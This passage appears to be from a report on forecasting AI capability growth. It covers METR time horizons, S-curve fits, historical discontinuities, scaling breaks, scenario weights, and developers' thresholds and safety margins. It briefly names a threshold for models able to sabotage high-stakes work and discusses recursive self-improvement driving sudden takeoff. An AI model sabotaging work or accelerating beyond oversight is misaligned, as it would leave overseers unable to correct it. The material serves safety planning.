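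Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. These results are consistent because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line up a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data.

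### From 12 hours to a working month

METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach a working month of 167 hours is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

Counting from early February 2026, the remaining 3.8 doublings would take about 337 days at a doubling time of 88.6 days, 497 days at 130.8 and 747 days at 196.5. The milestone would therefore arrive in January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028. All three dates are earlier than METR's published forecast of around 2030, which was made when horizons were much shorter. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, reaching the milestone would require 7.4 doublings, which at the slowest of these rates would take until early 2029.

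METR calculated the doubling times in January, and on 3 March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted success rates. The 12-hour estimate includes the correction, but the doubling times do not. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer. If it lowered the last horizon in the post-2024 series by the full 20% and left the first unchanged, the series would lose about a third of a doubling out of roughly six, and the doubling time would rise from 88.6 to about 94 days. That would delay the earliest date by about three weeks.

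The starting value is a bigger problem. In a March note published by METR (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated horizons using only the private tasks, about 85% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. It had done unusually well on a few public tasks that reward optimising code. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

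| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Days at 88.6 | Days at 130.8 | Days at 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, all tasks | 3.8 | 337 | 497 | 747 |
| 7 h 11 min, private tasks only | 4.5 | 402 | 594 | 892 |
| 5 hours, low end of METR's interval | 5.1 | 448 | 662 | 995 |
| 66 hours, high end of METR's interval | 1.3 | 119 | 175 | 263 |

The dates range from June 2026 to late October 2028, and all are based on the assumption of exponential growth. Anyone using this milestone to schedule safeguards should plan for the early part of the range as well as the middle.

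Related measurements show how quickly such a forecast can go out of date. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a different horizon, for tasks a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. The researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast this horizon. Their median prediction was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the test was close to its ceiling by then, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above their prediction for 2028.

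### The S-curve hypothesis

The opposite possibility is that horizons are about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons in ordinary units:

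h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts slowing down, was estimated at 6 June 2025. METR had dismissed a logistic fit partly because it placed this point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for a plateau. They suppose that a model's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

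h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this model, base ability and reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve. As one levels off, the other can keep the total growing, so a series of separate advances may look like a single exponential. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If this model is right, horizons will level off unless developers find another advance as large as reasoning.

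The idea is plausible, but the theorem offered in support covers a simpler case, a plain product of S-shaped curves. Each curve σ has a relative growth rate of 1 − σ, which falls as σ rises. The product's relative growth rate is the sum of these rates, so it can only fall. However, METR's doubling times show faster growth since 2024. The fitted model can produce this acceleration because its reasoning term starts from 1 and switches on only for reasoning models, but the theorem omits this feature.

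Ge and colleagues compared the models by their mean squared error. The last column gives the square root of that error, with horizons measured in minutes, as METR does.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
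| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The table measures how closely each curve matches the data used to fit it, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, so it supports the S-curve less strongly than it appears to. They also acknowledge that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's line. The errors also partly reflect what each model was fitted to. The model in the bottom row multiplies two exponentials, which become almost identical to a single exponential if the reasoning boost is close to zero, so it could have come close to METR's error. It did far worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, not to the horizons in the table.

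The choice of units also favours the single S-curve. The table scores both fits by their errors in minutes, which the S-curve is fitted to minimise, while METR minimises errors in log horizons. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes on the original suite, adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. Predicting half of GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only about 7. In logarithms, the GPT-4 miss would count about 50 times as much as the other one.

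METR's original estimates allow a rough reconstruction of the logistic curve. They were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 for Grok 4 in July, so the curve was probably near 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling there, so the ceiling was probably near 200 minutes. If the curve also passed through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, it would put GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at about six seconds. That is too low by a factor of 50, but this miss would add less than 2 to the mean squared error in the table.

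Measuring errors in minutes gives recent models more weight, which is defensible because they are probably a better guide to next year than GPT-2 is. But the result then depends mainly on the eight models released from September 2024 onward, which is a small number for fitting a curve with three parameters. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to establish their own forecast, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

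### Checking the curves against later models

Newer models allow a fairer test. METR first published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint and three weeks after METR published its own doubling times. The exponential forecasts below start from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 and run for 182 days. The S-curve forecast uses a ceiling 55% above the original 200 minutes, because the expanded suite raised GPT-5's horizon by that much.

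| Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling in 88.6 days | 14.8 hours |
| Exponential, doubling in 130.8 days | 9.4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling in 196.5 days | 6.8 hours |
| Single S-curve | at most 5.2 hours |
| METR's estimate, as corrected in March | 12 hours (interval 5–66) |

The two faster exponentials came closest and the S-curve was furthest off. But METR's interval includes all four forecasts, so the result for this one model isn't enough to rule out the S-curve.

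Other models add to the evidence against the single S-curve, which, as fitted, has very probably failed. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original suite, well above a 200-minute ceiling, although the interval began at 110 minutes. Ge and colleagues did not include that model in their list. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives METR's estimate as at least 16 hours, about three times the adjusted ceiling.

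The model with two S-curves is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only afterwards, so results from most AI models released before then could not distinguish the two forecasts. Both forecasts seem to have been too low. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would give about 6.4 hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February, even on the private tasks alone. This comparison is loose because the suite changed. A defender of the two-curve model could also refit it with a higher ceiling and still predict a plateau.

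### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Refitting is always possible while a curve is far below its ceiling. Let E be the value on an exponential, K the ceiling, and h the value on the logistic curve that starts out along that exponential. Then

1/h = 1/E + 1/K, so h/E = 1 − h/K

The second equation shows that the S-curve falls below the exponential by the same percentage as the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 1% lower at 1% of its ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower, or one doubling behind, at half. The possibilities for a model with a 12-hour horizon are as follows.

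| Ceiling | Exponential value at the same date | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 16 hours | 25% |
| 167 hours | 12.9 hours | 7% |
| 1,000 hours | 12.1 hours | 1% |

METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. A shortfall of 7% is too small to detect with intervals that wide, although a ceiling of 167 hours would mean that no model ever reached the month-long milestone. More models would help average out some of the error, but they all attempt the same tasks, so any peculiarities of the suite would affect them all. An evaluator with data this noisy would struggle to detect the bend before horizons were about halfway to the ceiling, which would be too late if the safeguards depended on a plateau.

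The same weakness affects forecasts of runaway growth. A participant in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers it plausible that horizons will become infinite at a finite date, as on Epoch's hyperbolic curve. The argument draws on a trend in the slope of the success curve, or how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but the participant calls this trend quite noisy and would rather extrapolate the horizons themselves. In Barry's note, his predictions for unseen families of tasks were best when all models shared one slope, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 scores. Much of the apparent variation in slope between models may therefore be noise.

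### The limit of METR's task suite

Measuring stronger models would normally help settle the dispute, but their horizons are longer than 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its current task suite. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and the suite has very few tasks that the strongest models usually fail. Their estimated horizons therefore depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

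Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which put the 50% point at longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

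The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Barry found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of about four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are also more likely to have been overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though he stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. A measured plateau near 16 hours, or a sudden leap beyond it, could therefore be an artifact of the task suite.

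METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development, and add in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026. So does a METR study quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which found Anthropic's internal index rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

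The evidence is still limited. Five months is a short time to detect a slowdown, and the human times for the new long tasks are estimates. METR also included open-ended work, on which models did much worse. METR's staff judged none of the models' new AI evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch's suspicion that the speed-up is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Naam also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are growing much more slowly. A milestone for month-long software tasks with automatic scoring can reasonably use the faster doubling times for now, but for month-long research projects they give at best an upper bound on the pace.

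## Estimating the chance of a jump, a plateau or a dip

A fitted trend can predict when models will reach a milestone, provided that nothing interrupts the trend. The data behind the trend can't show how likely an interruption is, so planners also need evidence about how often comparable trends have broken, how models behave as developers enlarge them, and what could speed up or stall AI development. Evaluators can often anticipate a jump caused only by all-or-nothing scoring, because they can track performance on the individual steps of the task. A real break in the trend is harder to anticipate, so the plan has to allow for one.

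### Continuity relative to inputs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind in April 2025, bases the company's safety plan on an explicit assumption of "approximate continuity". It assumes that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption doesn't cover progress over calendar time. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same increase would take 40 months. Capabilities would then improve more slowly over time, even if the gain from each tenfold increase in compute stayed the same.

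The plan can tolerate some surprises, but a jump mustn't take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step. Jumps must also be rare enough for a developer to handle at reasonable cost, and narrow enough that the model's other weaknesses still stop it from carrying out a complex harmful scheme.

If the assumption failed, DeepMind could no longer rely on its main method, testing safeguards on each generation of models and correcting mistakes before the next. It would also lose its reason for preparing only for capabilities it can foresee. Less predictable gains require wider safety margins, and if gains were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be impractical.

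DeepMind supports the assumption with four claims. Large jumps are rare in fields where many people work to improve the same thing. Broad benchmarks have risen smoothly. Single tasks sometimes jump, but almost never from chance to above 90% in one step. Finally, DeepMind considers the specific arguments for future jumps weak.

Predictions of performance on broad benchmarks have varied in accuracy. DeepMind cites Gadre and colleagues (2024), who predicted a larger model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. It also cites Owen (2024), whose predictions for two broad benchmarks were off by up to 20 points when extended over a tenfold increase in compute. In the opening example of a score rising to 90, the warning level was 20 points below the threshold. After 20 months of compute growth, a prediction error could be as large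 as that gap.

A search of the literature found only a few cases where performance on a single task jumped from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made one of these jumps on a set of math word problems, and GPT-4 made another on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Both models used roughly ten or more times as much compute as their predecessors, so models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise.

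### How often other technologies have jumped

For the claim that large jumps are rare, DeepMind relies on a historical survey, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020. It measures a discontinuity by how early the progress arrived:

size in years = (gain ÷ past gain per year) − years elapsed

If a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate, which is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

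AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps and eventually surveyed 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, with 88 such discontinuities in all. Only ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity, and they affected 12 of the trends. These events included the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

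A forecast from these counts depends on whether it uses the rate per year or per data point. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, which gives 0.4% over four years. But 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, which gives 13% over ten new records. AI developers can set ten records in far less time than shipbuilders or bridge engineers, so the choice of rate changes the estimate about thirtyfold, and neither rate is clearly the right one to use.

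A century of progress is also too large a threshold for AI. If time horizons double every 196.5 days, METR's long-run estimate, even a ten-year discontinuity would multiply them by about 400,000. A jump from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours would be only about two years early, so the survey wouldn't count it. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around the 2012 breakthrough AlexNet, showed a ten-year discontinuity. This is only mildly reassuring, because a ten-year threshold misses large jumps and the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

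The size of a jump also depends on the assumed curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fitted the earlier warships better.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose pace had changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, a change of pace coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it matches the recent case of reasoning models, which started higher than other models and then improved faster. A planner who sees a jump should therefore be slow to assume that the old pace will resume from the new level.

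### Breaks that appear as models grow

Experiments on models offer closer evidence, though much of it is now history and concerns small systems. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change direction as models or datasets grow:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being increased, such as compute or training data. The constant a is the value y approaches as x grows without limit, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is its initial slope on a logarithmic chart. Each break i occurs at x = dᵢ and changes the slope by cᵢ. A small fᵢ makes the break sharp. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law.

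For example, if a = 0, c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.4, each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by 21% well before the break and by 68% well after it. If c₁ were −0.4 instead, the error would start to rise with scale.

On a standard set of tests, this formula extrapolated better than any of four simpler formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. Its flexibility is less impressive, since with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. More importantly, it could not predict a break from earlier data alone when Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The curve broke at about 415 training examples, but they needed data from runs of 720 or more to predict the rest of it. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415.

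In the example above, a gradual break (f = 1) lowers the error by nearly 4% at a tenth of the break's scale, which careful measurement might detect, but a sharp break (f = 0.1) lowers it there by less than one part in a hundred billion, which no realistic number of small experiments would reveal.

Performance can also get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. If it recovers in still larger models, the scaling is U-shaped. Hindsight Neglect came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Performance on it fell as models grew, but GPT-4 scored much higher. Extrapolating the earlier decline would have predicted a further drop.

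Chance in training also causes breaks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained small models with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. At many model sizes, scores on adding numbers longer than those in training fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Some series of runs therefore showed a jump and others a smooth rise, although the method was the same.

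Suppose the share of runs in the high cluster grows from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% over four model sizes. The average rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model at each size gets either a low or a high result each time, and has a 12% chance of a high result at the second size and a low one at the third. That would look like a dip, even if the method hadn't changed. Frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs, so outsiders don't know how much of this variation remains at that scale.

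### Reliable averages and unreliable tasks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines, task by task, the study by Gadre and colleagues that DeepMind cites for its accurate average. Performance followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the model's loss, on 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the rest, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend or rose in an S-shaped breakthrough.

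The 61% covers all five irregular patterns, and breakthroughs are only one of them, so it isn't the share of capabilities that jump. Some of the other patterns may come from how researchers ran the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in one study but followed a regular trend in another. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might make such predictions more reliable.

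The result still matters for thresholds, because errors that cancel out in an average across tasks remain in a forecast for a single task. A regulator setting a threshold for AI's ability to find software flaws needs a forecast of that ability, which a smooth general index can't provide. DeepMind responds that a model that leaps ahead in one narrow skill would still be limited by its other skills. This argument is persuasive for long plans that require many abilities, but less so if a human expert can supply the ones the model lacks.

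### Where breaks come from

A new training method can make capabilities jump and then improve at a different rate. DeepMind accepts that such a method could follow its own scaling law and start well above existing models, although it considers this unlikely. Outsiders can also cause a jump by discovering a much better way to prompt a model or connect it to tools. Systems already in public use could then suddenly gain abilities that nobody tested before release.

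Shortages tend to produce slowdowns or plateaus. Developers could run out of useful training data or funding. Leicht wrote in 2024 that steady gains require ever more expensive computing power, and that investors will cut back if profits don't follow. A switch to a different technical approach could also cause a lull. He expected any such plateau to be temporary, because cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually make investment attractive again. He foresaw a burst of progress afterwards, which could spread unusually fast because businesses would already have AI built into their products.

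Power and chips also limit growth in training compute. DeepMind relies on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, who asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Growth at that rate would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's. They found this technically feasible, with data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts and chips equivalent to 100 million of Nvidia's H100s. They also expected there to be enough data, and didn't expect the minimum time for each training step to prevent such a run. But it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Fourfold annual growth is also faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (twofold a year) or genome sequencing (3.3-fold), so a slower pace before 2030 would not be surprising.

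A developer can also pause a training run deliberately, as Google's framework provides for when safeguards aren't ready. If the company keeps buying chips and doing research during the pause, it may catch up with the old trend soon after training resumes. A chart of capability by date would then show a plateau followed by a jump, even though the inputs had accumulated steadily. If the company instead withdrew the best publicly available model, the public would have only weaker ones. A chart of all-time records would miss this dip because it would still include the withdrawn model's score.

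### Smooth inputs with abrupt effects

If smooth growth can itself have abrupt effects, a break needs none of these causes. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligent AI, argues that it can, using the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to a certain average number of new ones. If that average is 0.99, a thousand neutrons will dwindle to almost nothing after a thousand generations. At 1.01, each original neutron will have about 21,000 descendants after the same number of generations. Adding a little uranium can raise the average from 0.99 to 1.01 without changing how individual collisions work.

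The page suggests that something similar happened in human evolution. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans have gone to the moon. The page concedes that the thresholds humans crossed may not apply to AI, which had some knowledge of language and science from the start. Its main point is that nobody knows where AI's thresholds are, so a smooth chart doesn't prove they are far away.

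DeepMind considers threshold effects the best argument for future jumps. As a small example, it notes that asking a model to reason in steps begins to help only above a certain size. But performance rises with size both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the threshold is just the size at which the first overtakes the second. Performance with step-by-step reasoning improves smoothly in aggregate. DeepMind also argues more broadly that other technologies have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare.

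Technologies have made sudden jumps in the past, but at least one may have been predictable. Aircraft improved gradually for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile of 1957 was a similar case, since an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across at all. But Grace points out that an observer who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. For AI, it is hard to know which underlying trend to follow.

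Feedback from AI research is the most specific candidate for the cause of a jump. Its effect depends on r, the number of doublings in software efficiency that each doubling of research effort produces. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more research effort. In a simple model with a fixed stock of chips, percentage growth keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, so a small change in r could alter the whole path. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate of r for computer chess of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and estimates for other fields that are mostly above 1 but statistically inconclusive. The model ignores the need for experiments, which would slow growth.

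DeepMind accepts that such a loop could cause a jump in calendar time, but it counts automated research as an input, so its assumption would still hold. This makes the assumption much less useful for a dated plan, because regulators and safety teams work to a calendar and would still have only weeks or months to respond. DeepMind proposes using AI to speed up the safety work as well, which helps only if people can trust that work by then.

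### From causes to scenario weights

To turn this evidence into scenario weights, a planner first chooses the measure, its scale, the period and the size of jump that would disrupt the plan. The planner then estimates the chance that the current pace will continue through the period and divides the remaining probability among specific causes of a change. Each scenario needs a rule that produces a date, and the weights must add up to 100%.

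An imaginary forecast starts at the beginning of 2027 with a time horizon of 32 hours. The milestone is a working year, or about 2,000 hours, which is six doublings away. The current pace is one doubling every four months, close to METR's estimate for models since 2023. METR's series has had about one clear break in seven years. If breaks arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in four years would be about 44%. The table uses 60% instead, because compute growth may be hard to sustain and AI may begin to speed up its own development. The increase and the split among causes are judgments.

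| Illustrative scenario | Weight | Milestone reached | Time from 500 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace continues | 40% | January 2029 | 8 months |
| Doubling time lengthens to 6.5 months | 15% | April 2030 | 13 months |
| Plateau after one year, lasting beyond 2030 | 10% | Not by 2030 | None within the period |
| Plateau after one year, lasting 18 months; old trend regained in the next 6 | 5% | October 2029 | 2 months |
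| Best models withdrawn after one year; progress resumes where it stopped 6 months later | 5% | July 2029 | 8 months |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 15% | March 2028 | 3 months |
| Eightfold jump after one year | 10% | January 2028 | No time |

With these weights, the chance of reaching the milestone is 25% by mid-2028, 75% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2030. The median date is January 2029, the same as on the straight-line path, but this hides the effect of the other scenarios. They imply a 30% chance that going from 500 to 2,000 hours takes three months or less, compared with eight months on the straight-line path.

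The scenarios span the same range for 2030 as the three outcomes that Bengio and colleagues consider plausible in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The report's executive summary gives no probabilities for these outcomes. If the jump counts as acceleration and the withdrawal as a slowdown, the weights in the table are 35% for a slowdown or plateau, 40% for the current pace and 25% for acceleration. A range for 2030 can hide a temporary stall. With the 18-month plateau, an observer in early 2029 would report that progress had stalled, but by the end of 2030 the horizon would be back on its old trend.

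The weights that affect a decision deserve the most scrutiny. Moving ten percentage points from the current pace to the lasting plateau lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 from 90% to 80%, but leaves the chance of short notice at 30%. Moving the same ten points to the jump instead raises the chance of short notice to 40% and leaves the chance for 2030 unchanged. A finance ministry planning for 2030 should therefore focus on the weight given to the plateau, while a developer deciding when to start building safeguards should focus on the weight given to the jump.

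## Setting a capability threshold and its safety margin

A developer that takes sudden jumps in capability seriously has to start building safeguards while its models are still well below the dangerous level. How large this margin should be depends on how fast capability is growing, how often the developer tests, and how long the safeguards take to build. It also depends on whether anyone can tell that a model has reached the threshold, which depends partly on how the threshold is worded.

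### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

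In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete that work itself when connected to laboratory tools.

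Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them specifically for cyberattacks. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second if it can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The third covers models that could sabotage high-stakes work. The fourth covers automated research and includes a test of how fast AI is progressing.

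Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and, as described earlier, runs tests meant to detect a model's approach to them.

Some of this wording protects against drift by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic suggests comparing the help a model gives weapons developers with what they would have in a world with only 2023's AI models. If a developer instead compared each model with its predecessor, a long series of small gains could reach a dangerous level without any single gain counting as significant.

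But none of the biological or cyber definitions includes a score, so evaluators have to decide which test results count as "significant" help or "many" hardened systems. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive.

### What a crossing obliges a developer to do

For a High model, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it published this version in April 2025, so the instruction for Critical models was to "halt further development" until it had. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

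Anthropic had a comparable rule from 2023, when it pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, when a model crosses the second weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers also make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause this kind of harm, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard unconditionally.

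A duty to delay remains in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

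The situation that seems most likely in a close race falls between these, with several companies having such models and at least one having weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had already met the automated-research threshold, judging by what it expects from future models, and that it was still "evaluating the implications".

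Google's framework, as mentioned earlier, provides for a hold on deployment or development if safeguards aren't ready in time.

### Testing schedules and Anthropic's old buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tied testing to growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic had to retest a model after a fourfold increase, or after three months of improvements following the main training run. It also aimed to keep a buffer of at least a sixfold increase in effective compute between a model and a threshold.

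Converting these numbers into time requires an assumed growth rate. Anthropic's current policy gives the example of compute and algorithmic efficiency each growing threefold, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. If that took a year, a fourfold increase would take 7.6 months and a sixfold increase 9.8 months. If a model's effective compute grew by the full fourfold between tests, the remaining buffer would be a factor of 1.5, which leaves about 2.2 months to prepare safeguards. At double the pace, or 81-fold growth a year, all these times would halve. A schedule based on compute therefore brings tests forward when effective compute grows faster, but the buffer also leaves less time to prepare.

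In its October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days behind schedule and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic couldn't confidently predict how capable a scaled-up model would be. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. But a buffer is supposed to protect against that assumption being wrong, so the assumption is a weak reason for doing without one.

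Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that frequent tests had taken staff time away from better ones. It also replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Since the 2026 rewrite, it has instead promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, safeguards and overall level of risk. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

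OpenAI tests models during development and before release. Because it now releases models more often, it relies on automated tests that it can repeat quickly, and it checks them with periodic deeper studies.

### Deriving the margin

With the sixfold buffer, Anthropic had difficulty predicting capability from compute. A developer that can measure the capability directly and has a trend for it can calculate a margin from that trend. Let X be the threshold and W the warning level, both on the same measure. Let d be the doubling time, T the interval between tests, and L the time needed to get safeguards ready.

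In the worst case, a model scores just under W on one test and passes W the next day. The developer finds out only at the next test, after time T, and then needs time L to prepare. By then capability has grown by a factor of 2^((T+L)/d). For the safeguards to be ready in time, that growth must not carry the model past X:

W × 2^((T+L)/d) ≤ X, so W = X / 2^((T+L)/d)

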